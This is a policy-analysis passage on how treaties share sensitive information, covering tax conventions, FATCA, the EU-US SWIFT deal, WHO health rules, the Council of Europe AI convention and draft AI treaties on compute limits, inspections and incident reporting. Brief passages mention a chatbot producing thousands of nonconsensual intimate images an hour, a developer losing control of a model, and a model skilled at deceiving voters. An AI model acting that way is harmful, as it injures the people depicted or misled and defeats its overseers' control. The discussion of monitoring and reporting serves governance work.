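The 1988 Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters has many members, as an AI treaty might, but they exchange tax records directly with each other. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, helps to administer the convention but does not collect the records.

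The United States joined the original convention. The U.S. Senate's *Protocol Amending the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (2012) explains, article by article, how a 2010 protocol would widen its duties. A government could no longer refuse a request just because a bank held the information, or because the government did not need it for its own taxes. Nor could a government refuse in order to protect its "essential interests", though an exception for public policy would remain. The protocol would also open the convention to countries outside the OECD and the Council of Europe, if the existing parties all agreed to invite them.

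The United States signed the protocol on 27 May 2010, the day it opened for signature, and President Barack Obama sent it to the Senate two years later. The Foreign Relations Committee had approved it by 2014 and approved it again in 2016, according to the Congressional Record (2016). McConnell did not include it in the 2019 votes, and the full Senate has never voted on it.

The OECD's *Jurisdictions Participating in the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (2026) lists 152 countries and territories. By 15 January 2026, the amended convention was in force in 144 of them, including China and Russia. The other eight had signed but not ratified it. The United States had waited the longest of the eight, four years longer than the next, Gabon, which signed in 2014.

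*Rand Paul's Stand Against Tax Treaties Is More Important Than You Think*, an opinion article in Accounting Today that backed Paul, called the protocol "dead on arrival" but argued that the bilateral treaties could proceed with one change. Treating them differently makes some sense, because a senator who approves a treaty with Spain knows who will receive the data, whereas new countries can keep joining a multilateral convention. An AI agency with a growing membership would raise the same concern unless its rules kept each country's reports from the other members.

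### How FATCA bypassed the Senate

While Paul held up the treaties, the United States obtained a great deal of bank data from abroad. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010 as part of a jobs bill, requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. A bank that refuses loses 30 percent of certain payments it receives from the United States.

Many banks could not comply without breaking their own countries' privacy laws, so the US Treasury negotiated agreements with more than 100 governments. Under the more common version, a bank reports to its own country's tax authority, which forwards the data to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under the other, banks report directly to the IRS.

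The Treasury treated all of these as executive agreements and did not submit them to the Senate. Partner countries often did have to pass legislation. Canada's Parliament, for example, passed the necessary law in 2014 as part of a budget bill. Paul and several Americans with ties abroad sued in 2015, arguing among other things that the agreements needed the Senate's consent. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2017 because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury that entitled them to sue, so it did not rule on that argument.

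An administration can make FATCA agreements without the Senate, but it needs legislation to offer partners equal information in return. Many of the agreements promise partners some information, but less than the United States receives. For instance, American banks report the interest that a foreign customer earns but not the account balance. The Treasury promised to seek equal exchange, and the Obama administration asked Congress to make American banks report more, but Congress did not.

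An AI agreement could follow the same model. Congress might require foreign companies to report large training runs if they wanted to buy American chips, and the executive branch could then settle the details with each government. The data would go to the US government instead of an international agency, and American companies would have no new reporting duties. If partner governments demanded equivalent reports from American companies, the administration would probably need another law.

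### The European Parliament and SWIFT

European legislators also objected to sending bank data abroad, but these objectors were a majority, and they won changes. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get copies of those messages from SWIFT's American data centre to trace terrorist funds. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth explains that SWIFT later moved its copy of European data from the United States to Europe. From then on, Washington needed the EU's cooperation to get the data.

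The EU's member governments approved a nine-month interim agreement on 30 November 2009. The next day the Lisbon Treaty took effect and gave the European Parliament the power to refuse such agreements. The interim agreement began to apply on 1 February 2010, before the full Parliament had voted. Jean Lambert, a British member of the Greens/EFA group, said governments had "sidelined" Parliament for asking difficult questions.

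On 11 February Parliament refused consent to the interim agreement by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions. Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA* reproduces a press release in which Parliament cites concerns about privacy, proportionality and reciprocity. Shortly before, members had voted 305 to 290 against postponing the decision. If eight of the 305 had voted the other way, the agreement would have survived that day. Resentment at the governments' timing could easily have accounted for eight votes, so the result does not measure concern about privacy alone.

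Most opponents did not want to end the programme. Martin Schulz, who led the Socialist group, asked for "a new and better deal", according to Finextra's *Parliament votes to scrap EU-US Swift data transfer deal*. The European Commission negotiated one, and on 8 July Parliament approved it by 484 votes to 109, with 12 abstentions. The new agreement changed several safeguards:

- Europol, the EU's police agency, had to check that each American request met the agreement's terms before SWIFT sent any data. Under the interim agreement, a national authority would have done this.
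- An EU appointee in Washington joined the independent overseers who monitored the Treasury's searches and could block them.
- The text expressly excluded data on payments within the Single Euro Payments Area, the EU's system for euro transfers.
- American officials generally needed a member state's consent before passing information about its citizens or residents to a third country.
- The agreement set out how people could ask to see, correct or delete their data, and promised access to American courts whatever a person's nationality.

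SWIFT still had to send data in bulk because it could not search individual messages, and the Treasury could still keep unused data for up to five years. To win over members who disliked bulk transfers, the Commission agreed to draw up plans within a year for a European system that would search the data in Europe and send only the results.

The promises proved weaker in practice. In March 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors reported that the American requests were too abstract to check properly, but Europol had approved them all. In 2013 the Commission decided not to propose the European search system. That October, after leaked documents suggested that American intelligence had tapped SWIFT directly, Parliament voted 280–254 to call for suspending the agreement. The vote was not binding, and the Commission left the agreement in force.

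Parliament had the most influence before it consented, so a legislature considering an AI treaty would be wise to insist that safeguards be in place before it votes, especially any that depend on a new technical system. The SWIFT dispute is weaker evidence of whether legislators would trust an international agency, because the recipient was the US Treasury, which wanted the data for its own investigations, and Parliament's remedy was to put a European agency between SWIFT and the Treasury.

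### The duty to report disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, in their current form since 2005, require governments to tell WHO about dangerous outbreaks. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event. It must then notify WHO within 24 hours if the answer to at least two of these four questions is yes:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
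3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

For a few diseases, such as smallpox, a government must notify WHO of even a single case. The government must then keep sending details, including laboratory results and numbers of deaths. WHO may also ask about reports from other sources, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply. WHO may release information from a government's notification only in certain circumstances, such as when it declares an international emergency or confirms that the disease has spread across borders.

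Governments do not always comply with the International Health Regulations, which contain no penalties. WHO learned of the first known cluster of COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a Chinese website rather than from a formal notification. On 1 January it asked the Chinese government for information, and it received an answer two days later.

Prompt reporting can also harm the country that reports. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. The South African government complained that this punished the country for its skill in detecting variants. In Carnegie and Carson's terms, the restrictions were an adaptation cost. Confidentiality rules could not have solved the problem, because keeping the report secret would have defeated its purpose. If a country reported an AI accident,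 other governments might likewise ban its companies' models. Negotiators could reduce the risk by asking members not to impose restrictions stricter than the evidence justified. The health rules include such a duty, but many governments disregarded it in 2021.

### Amendments that take effect unless a country objects

Unusually, the Regulations became binding without requiring each member's explicit consent. Under WHO's constitution, members can adopt health regulations by majority vote at the World Health Assembly. The regulations then bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation before a deadline. Amendments work similarly.

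The United States accepted the 2005 International Health Regulations as an executive agreement, without a Senate vote, and entered a reservation about its federal system of government. It also stated that it would not report health risks outside its territory if doing so would undermine its military operations. That statement in effect gave it a limited national security exclusion.

An AI agency could use the opt-out method to keep its reporting rules current, for example by changing the amount of computing power above which companies must report a training run. Legislators reluctant to give up control over future duties could approve the treaty on the condition that the government notify them of each amendment well before the deadline for opting out.

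The opt-out method can also make it easy for a new government to reverse its predecessor's policy. In 2022 President Joe Biden's administration proposed changes to the Regulations, some of which would have sped up information sharing. In June 2024 the Assembly adopted amendments that created a new level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", a committee to oversee the rules, and arrangements to help poorer countries find money. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and began to withdraw the United States from WHO. His administration rejected the amendments on 18 July, one day before the deadline. Italy and Israel also rejected them, according to *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel*, published by C-Fam, a campaign group that opposed the amendments.

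The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrongly claimed in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns. The Regulations define WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. In a joint statement that HHS published the same day, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio objected to vague wording, digital health documents and China's influence over WHO, and said the changes threatened national sovereignty, free speech and privacy. They did not criticise the basic duty to notify WHO of an outbreak.

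The rejection did not cancel the earlier Regulations. The administration said the amendments would have bound the United States even after it left WHO. By the same reasoning, the older duty to notify would still apply after the country's departure in January 2026, though WHO would have little means to enforce it.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty that each country has to ratify. The World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025 without American participation. It will take effect after 60 ratifications, but no country can sign yet because negotiators have not finished its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. The annex would require countries to quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to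 WHO as they produced them, and would donate at least half of that share.

Governments disagree mainly about the link between data and benefits. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. But if nobody knew which company had used a sequence, poorer countries could not hold that company to its promise to share vaccines. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that in September governments were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, and which laboratories and databases would take part.

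Legislatures cannot ratify the pandemic agreement until negotiators finish its annex. Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026 and now aim to present the annex to the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports that three more rounds will follow between January and March.

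The United States has been seeking similar data through bilateral deals. Human Rights Watch's *US: Global Health Aid Tied to Harmful Conditions* (2026) examined seven agreements with African governments and found that they made health aid conditional on access to disease surveillance data and pathogen samples. Zimbabwe withdrew from talks in February 2026. According to *World Insights* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, Zimbabwe's government complained that Washington offered no outbreak data in return and no guaranteed access to the resulting medicines. Ghana refused a deal that would have required 25 years of health records. *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data* (Zimba, 2026) reports that in October Zambia was preparing to sign a revised agreement without the clauses on patient data and samples.

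Kenya signed its agreement before it was challenged in court. The High Court suspended transfers of health data under the agreement, and an appeal court lifted the suspension in May 2026. Allan Maleche, a critic of the agreement, argues in Musenze's *Africa pushes back on US health deals over data, power* that countries lose control over their data systems when governments conclude such deals without legislative review. A vote in parliament might have exposed the objections before the government was committed, though it would not have prevented a lawsuit.

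These deals show that the Trump administration valued other countries' outbreak data while rejecting new WHO rules. If an AI treaty required governments with few AI companies to report incidents but gave them no access to safety research or advanced models, they could respond as Zimbabwe did to its health deal.

### What moved each outcome

Paul had only three allies when the Senate voted on his privacy amendment. He could delay his colleagues, but they did not need his vote, so they had little reason to accept his terms. The treaties advanced when business lobbying, and later competition with China over lithium, persuaded Senate leaders to take the time needed to overcome his opposition. Critics in the European Parliament had a majority, and the United States could not get the bank data without their consent, so they obtained new safeguards within five months. American policy on the health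 rules changed because the presidency changed hands. Better confidentiality rules would probably not have preserved American support for the amendments to those rules, since the new administration objected mainly to the WHO's authority.

An AI treaty could face all of these obstacles, but privacy would probably be a smaller one. Paul and the European Parliament were protecting personal records, which a report on a training run need not contain. But incident reports might include users' conversations with a model, and negotiators could require governments to remove names and other identifying details before sharing them.

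A change of government would be harder to guard against, because a later president might withdraw from an AI treaty even if the Senate had consented to it, as presidents have from other treaties. Implementing legislation would offer some protection. A law requiring companies to report to an American regulator would remain in force until Congress repealed it, so the regulator would still have the information if a later administration wanted to rejoin.

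## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The only binding international treaty specifically on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The convention's requirements to provide information are very light, and governments do not have to apply it to national security. Even so, by late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, and it was not in force.

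### What governments would have to report

The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties, where representatives of the governments that have joined meet. The first report is due within two years of joining, and later ones are due "periodically". Each report describes what the government has done to apply the convention to public bodies and to deal with risks from private companies. Officials could write most of it from their own laws and policy papers, without asking AI companies for information.

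The Conference will decide the format of the reports after the convention takes effect. Legislators therefore cannot know which questions their government would have to answer, whereas the 1974 oil agreement listed the subjects in advance. But the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so a state that joins early can resist rules that would let the others impose a burdensome format.

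The parties must also exchange "relevant and useful information" about aspects of AI that could significantly help or harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This includes risks found in research or in private companies, so the duty is the closest the convention comes to incident reporting. It can also apply to unreleased systems, which most of the convention does not cover. For example, if a government learned that a model still in testing was very good at deceiving voters, it might have to warn the other parties.

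The duty to exchange information is weak, however, because it applies only "as appropriate". Unlike the international health rules, the AI convention sets no test for what to report and no deadline. It also doesn't provide for inspections or set confidentiality rules for what the parties exchange. Confidentiality rules are hardly needed while each government can choose what to share.

The convention's more demanding obligations are domestic. Each party must have at least one independent body with enough powers, expertise and money to oversee compliance. Governments may give this job to an existing regulator, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024). *First legally binding international AI convention faces uphill struggle as hype cools* (Hersey, 2024) reported that, in August 2024, no state had yet told the Council of Europe which body it would use.

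None of these duties is aimed at frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the convention's rules on risk cover AI systems in general, not the capabilities of general-purpose models. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions in that study had negotiated or signed the convention, but this gave none of them an obligation aimed at such models.

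### Exemptions for security and choices about companies

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. National defence is outside the convention. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers the civilian use of systems that also have security uses, as well as police work that does not involve national security. But the convention gives no outside body the power to overrule a government that relies on the exemption, and the government does not have to tell the other parties that it is doing so.

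The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For other companies, which include most AI developers, each government must address the risks but can choose how. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report accepts voluntary measures as one way to address the risks.

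The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three of these statements. Norway promised to apply the principles and obligations to companies. Ukraine chose other measures but did not name them. The EU said it would apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act.

These choices give governments much of the freedom they would otherwise seek through reservations. The convention allows only one reservation, for federal states whose central government lacks power over some of the subjects it covers. The negotiators therefore wrote the exclusions into the text, where legislatures could see them before voting.

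Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer who took part in the drafting for civil society groups, said that governments had "watered down" the convention, according to BusinessLIVE's *Britain, EU to sign first international AI treaty* (2024). She objected to the security exemption and the lighter scrutiny of companies. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute, finds that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. Hoxtell expects the compromises on companies and national security to make the convention less effective, but says that compromise also made it acceptable to more countries.

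The Council of Europe wanted wide acceptance from the start. In 2020 one of its committees studied whether to draft a detailed convention or a "framework" of broad principles. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the committee saw three reasons to prefer a framework: detailed obligations might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to be bound by a framework. Stoyanova found that the negotiators then lowered the level of protection in successive drafts, though she argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weak.

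### Who has signed and ratified

As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch database listed 21 signatories and one ratification:

| Signatories | Number | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1 | 1 |
| Council of Europe members outside the EU, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine | 15 | 0 |
| Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay | 5 | 0 |

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, and at least three must come from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. No EU member state has signed separately. Unless one does, at least three of the 15 members in the table will have to ratify.

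Until the convention takes effect, there is no Conference of the Parties, and the EU does not have to submit a report. If four more signatories, including three Council of Europe members, ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. The first reports would then be due by the spring of 2029, more than four and a half years after the signing ceremony.

### The European Parliament's vote

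The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 455 members voted in favour and 101 against, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

The MEPs in charge of the text, including Paulo Cunha, a Portuguese member from the centre-right, presented it as an extension of what the EU was already doing. dnoticias.pt's *Parlamento Europeu aprova assinatura de acordo sobre inteligência artificial* reports that the convention places existing EU policies on AI in an internationally recognised framework. Dimitris Tsiodras, who handled the text for the centre-right European People's Party, said joining showed the EU's commitment to developing AI safely, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast.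 In its summary, Parliament emphasised protecting children from manipulative chatbots.

That summary doesn't break down the vote by party or show why 101 members voted against. Some may have found the convention too weak, while others may have opposed any regulation of AI. The 455 votes in favour also show little about attitudes to information duties, because the EU will only have to report on its own policies. But in 2010, Parliament refused consent to an agreement to give European bank records to the US Treasury.

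Approval was also unusually easy. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the resolution that members adopted, cites the EU's powers over the internal market, under which Parliament and the Council had already passed the AI Act. Stoyanova quotes the Council's decision to implement the convention "exclusively" through that act and other EU law. Members therefore did not have to pass a second law, the step that delayed American ratification of the Additional Protocol by almost three years.

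### Ordinary delay

Two years is not a long time for a treaty. The United States took an average of about four years to submit and approve the treaties that Kelley and Pevehouse studied. Four of the 15 Council of Europe members in the table signed the AI convention only after November 2025. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but gave its officials until the end of 2026 to draft the necessary legal changes for public consultation.

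The Council of Europe's Budapest convention on cybercrime is a closer comparison, because it also needed five ratifications, including three by members. It opened for signature on 23 November 2001, received its fifth ratification in March 2004 and took effect that July. It had four ratifications when it was the age that the AI convention reached in October 2026. It also required more difficult legislation, since members had to criminalise acts such as hacking and give their police powers to preserve and seize computer data.

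Part of the difference comes from which countries were available to ratify. The first five to join the cybercrime convention were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. The last four now belong to the EU, and none of them has signed the AI convention separately. Albania signed it only in June 2026. The EU's decision to join as a bloc brought in 27 countries' markets, but it also meant that most of the states that had ratified quickly in the past would not ratify separately.

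Larger countries were slow to join the cybercrime convention too. The United States ratified it in 2006, Germany in 2009 and Britain in 2011. It would therefore be normal for Britain or the United States to take years to ratify the AI convention, but that would not explain why none of the smaller signatories has ratified it.

Moldova, for instance, signed on the first day, and its parliament has since dealt with newer treaties. Fomin's *Moldova ratifies convention on compensation for Ukraine war damage* reports that it ratified a December 2025 convention on that subject. Moldpres' *Moldovan parliament ratifies, in first reading, Council of Europe Convention on Co-Production* reports that in May 2026 Moldova also signed a Council of Europe convention on television series, which parliament approved in first reading within seven months. The AI convention offers Moldova nothing as immediate as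 these two treaties, one of which concerns a war next door while the other helps Moldovan producers work with foreign partners.

The British government can ratify a treaty without winning a vote, so a hostile legislature cannot explain its delay. When Britain signed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the convention would strengthen the country's "domestic approach to the technology" once in force, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. The government also promised to work with regulators, the devolved administrations and local authorities to implement it. That work takes time, but the government decides how much priority to give it.

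### Fear of the monitoring forum

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer based in Washington, has studied why governments signed the convention but did not ratify it. According to an account of his analysis that the Hungarian news site Portfolio published in September 2026, governments may be wary of the Conference of the Parties, in addition to facing the usual delays of domestic approval. The Conference would interpret the convention and monitor how governments carried it out, though it is not a court and cannot impose penalties. Over time, it might create shared expectations that limited those governments' freedom to regulate AI, while competitors outside the convention kept theirs.

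This fear is reasonable for a government that wants to keep regulation light. The explanatory report says that parties should take the Conference's non-binding recommendations into account in good faith. The EU would also bring detailed rules of its own and might persuade other members to treat them as the standard. But no amendment can take effect until every party has accepted it, and a party can leave with about three months' notice.

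The evidence for this explanation is limited. Norway has already promised to apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, which a government worried about outside pressure to regulate them would be unlikely to volunteer to do. Andorra and San Marino have not ratified either, although they have no large AI industry to protect from the Conference. Fear of the Conference is a more plausible explanation for the United States, whose current administration has rejected international governance of AI.

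### Little to gain from ratifying

Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is a binding treaty in form but so far works mainly as a signal. By signing, a government can already say that it supports the first binding AI treaty, and it takes on a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification would also require reports and an oversight body, but it wouldn't bring the government much more credit.

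Members of the cybercrime convention help each other obtain electronic evidence, which their police need when a suspect's data is abroad. American chemical companies wanted the treaty covering their industry because they would have lost sales if the United States had stayed out. The AI convention does not open foreign markets to its members' companies, give its members access to advanced models, or restrict trade with countries that stay out. In Putnam's terms, these governments lose almost nothing by having no agreement, so they have little reason to put ratification ahead of other business.

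The EU is an exception that fits this explanation. Ratifying required little of it because it had already passed the AI Act, and it stood to benefit if other countries adopted principles close to its own. But the EU may have ratified simply because it had little work to do in preparing new laws, and one case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, published after the convention's adoption in May 2024, warned that a UN treaty on AI might run into the same problem as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the nuclear-armed states have refused to join. The nuclear treaty still collected 50 ratifications in about three years, from countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up and wanted others to disarm. By contrast, the United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, signed the AI convention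 on the first day, but too few small countries have ratified it to bring it into force.

Lack of benefit therefore seems to explain more of the delay than fear of the Conference. The small number of available countries and the usual slowness of governments seem to explain much of the rest. The committee that studied the options in 2020 may have been right that states would accept a vague text more readily, since a stricter one might have attracted fewer than 21 signatures. But weak duties did not make governments ratify quickly. Negotiators of a treaty with heavier reporting duties would need to offer members something they could not get by signing alone, such as access to safety research or recognition of their companies' safety tests. They should also count how many states are likely to ratify early before deciding how many ratifications the treaty needs.

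## What draft AI agreements would ask legislatures to approve

Under the Council of Europe's convention, governments report on their own policies. Researchers have drafted agreements that would go much further, requiring governments to hand over information about particular training runs, computer chips and accidents. A lawyer advising legislators on one of these drafts would want to know what each duty covers, what harm a leak would do, and whether existing law already lets the government collect the information.

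### The most demanding draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would mainly limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than that.

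Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal, but a government would have to report each one to an international agency before it started. The report would include all the training code and data. Agency staff could examine these at the training site or through a secure channel, and could ask for copies of the model during and after training. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, which makes the requirement closer to licensing than to reporting.

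Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²² FLOP in about a week. At $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost less than $9,000. University laboratories and small companies would therefore need approval too, and legislators would hear complaints from many constituents besides the few companies that build frontier AI.

Each government would also have to:

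- submit a register of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, and update it at least every 90 days
- give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and wait for the agency's approval
- accept continuous checks on how the registered chips are used, through inspectors, cameras, power measurements or devices on the chips themselves
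- admit challenge inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year

The agency's governing council would at first have only two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to each challenge inspection, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. That veto would reassure senators who fear intrusion, but not those who fear Chinese cheating. Some senators thought inspections under the test ban treaty were too hard to obtain. Legislatures in other countries would be accepting inspections that their governments could not veto.

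The draft requires the agency to protect commercial and state secrets, but also to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments, so China would see whatever American companies reported. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on checking compliance for themselves. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had stronger confidentiality rules. The agency would have kept reports of training runs to itself unless it found a violation. A run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, a period the agency could extend. But the earlier version also had a 15-member council that decided most questions by majority, so other countries could have outvoted the United States. The Senate would probably prefer the earlier version's confidentiality rules but the current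 draft's voting rule.

### Lighter designs

Scher and colleagues also describe, as a hypothetical and not a recommendation, how governments might work up to the full treaty in stages. In the second stage, the United States and China would send each other confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. These would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not model weights or algorithms. The two governments would also notify each other before major training runs and deployments. Other countries could volunteer similar information in a standard format. If the reports went to an agency instead, this would be a treaty of declarations, much like the Additional Protocol but without the inspections.

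A treaty could ask for even less and require reports only when something goes wrong. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites as a precedent, works this way. Deciding what counts as an incident is difficult. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for sorting incidents into those that need international coordination, those that merit an alert, and those that need no international response. Three kinds of event would qualify immediately, even if no one had yet been harmed: a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model.

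Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and found that five warranted international coordination and two warranted an alert. They discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a case of military targeting, which the criteria leave out because they follow existing military exclusions. One of the five involved the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexual or otherwise intimate images an hour of people who had not consented. No single image would have been serious enough to report, so the criteria let officials count related incidents together. The ten cases show that a short definition would miss a lot, though they can't be used to estimate how often the criteria would fail because the researchers chose them.

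The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) proposes binding rules only for extreme risks from the most powerful systems. Governments would keep full discretion over everything else, and even the common format for incident reports would be voluntary. Legislators might find this easy to approve. But they could not learn from incident reports alone whether a rival was secretly training a banned model, so a treaty that limited training would still need declarations or inspections.

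### What a leak would cost and what the law already covers

Developers usually learn of incidents first. A leaked incident report could bring lawsuits, frighten customers, or teach attackers how to repeat what happened. Incident reports are also the information that governments can most easily demand today. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must tell the EU AI Office what happened, which model was involved and what caused the incident (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025).

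These laws would miss some of the incidents that matter most to other countries. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident, but Gomez and colleagues point out that a theft counts only if harm follows. They find the same problem with most of the AI Act's definition. A company that discovered a theft early might have nothing to report, even though the thief could already be using the model abroad. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

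Test results are more sensitive. A thief who reads that a model can help design a pathogen learns which model is worth stealing, and the detailed test questions and answers could also be dangerous. SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk before they release a frontier model. The AI Act lets the European Commission test a model itself and ask for its source code.

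Neither law requires a company to hand over its code and data before it trains a model. With both, a competitor could copy much of the company's method, whereas an estimate of the computing power would reveal little. The laws also apply to much larger models than the MIRI draft does:

| Rule | Threshold |
|---|---|
| MIRI draft: report before training | 10²² FLOP |
| MIRI draft: ban | 10²⁴ FLOP |
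| EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk, which brings the strictest duties | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| SB 53: definition of a frontier model | 10²⁶ FLOP |

The draft would ban any new model that crossed the European or Californian threshold, so governments would need new powers to cover nearly all the training runs it would require them to report.

Data centre owners and cloud companies hold the information needed for a chip register, and manufacturers' sales records could help officials check it. A leak would show competitors how much capacity a company had and give an enemy a list of targets. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find any data centre with more than about 10,000 H100s, so a leak would mainly give away the locations of small and military sites. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a register. In 2023 President Joe Biden used a law on defence production to order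 American companies to report large clusters, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Continuous monitoring could expose the most, because data centres hold model weights and customers' data as well as the developer's own work. The United States stations its own inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act provides for foreign inspectors in data centres. Congress would have to authorise foreign inspectors, as it did for chemical plants, and deal with the same constitutional questions about warrants.

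A government that can collect information may still lack the power to send it abroad. California's SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to state bodies and the federal government, but does not mention international bodies. The EU's AI Act lets authorities share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it. Both laws would probably need to be amended before officials could send reports to a new international agency.

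### How AI differs from chemicals and uranium

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that nuclear inspectors rely on accounting, backed by seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved material. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from the accounts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists this as one of three common objections to an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. An agency can still count chips, which are physical and come from few manufacturers.

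Copying also makes leaks harder to remedy. A financial penalty like the one the Senate attached to the chemical weapons treaty may deter leaks, but it would not undo the leak of a model, so legislators would have more reason to insist that the agency never hold the weights.

A handful of companies own most of the valuable secrets in AI, while the chemical weapons treaty affected thousands of plants. An AI treaty would be cheaper to administer because inspectors would have few frontier developers to visit. But one leak could destroy much of a company's value, and each of these companies can afford to lobby against a treaty it fears.

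Military and civilian users also run the same chips. A national security exclusion did little harm to nuclear inspections in the United States because they were mainly meant to set an example. In an AI treaty, such an exclusion could let a government break the central limit. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a military data centre with 1,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two weeks. Their draft therefore has no national security exclusion, but it lets the agency use more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Armed forces would probably still object, and the Senate has never approved such a broad treaty duty without some right to withhold information.

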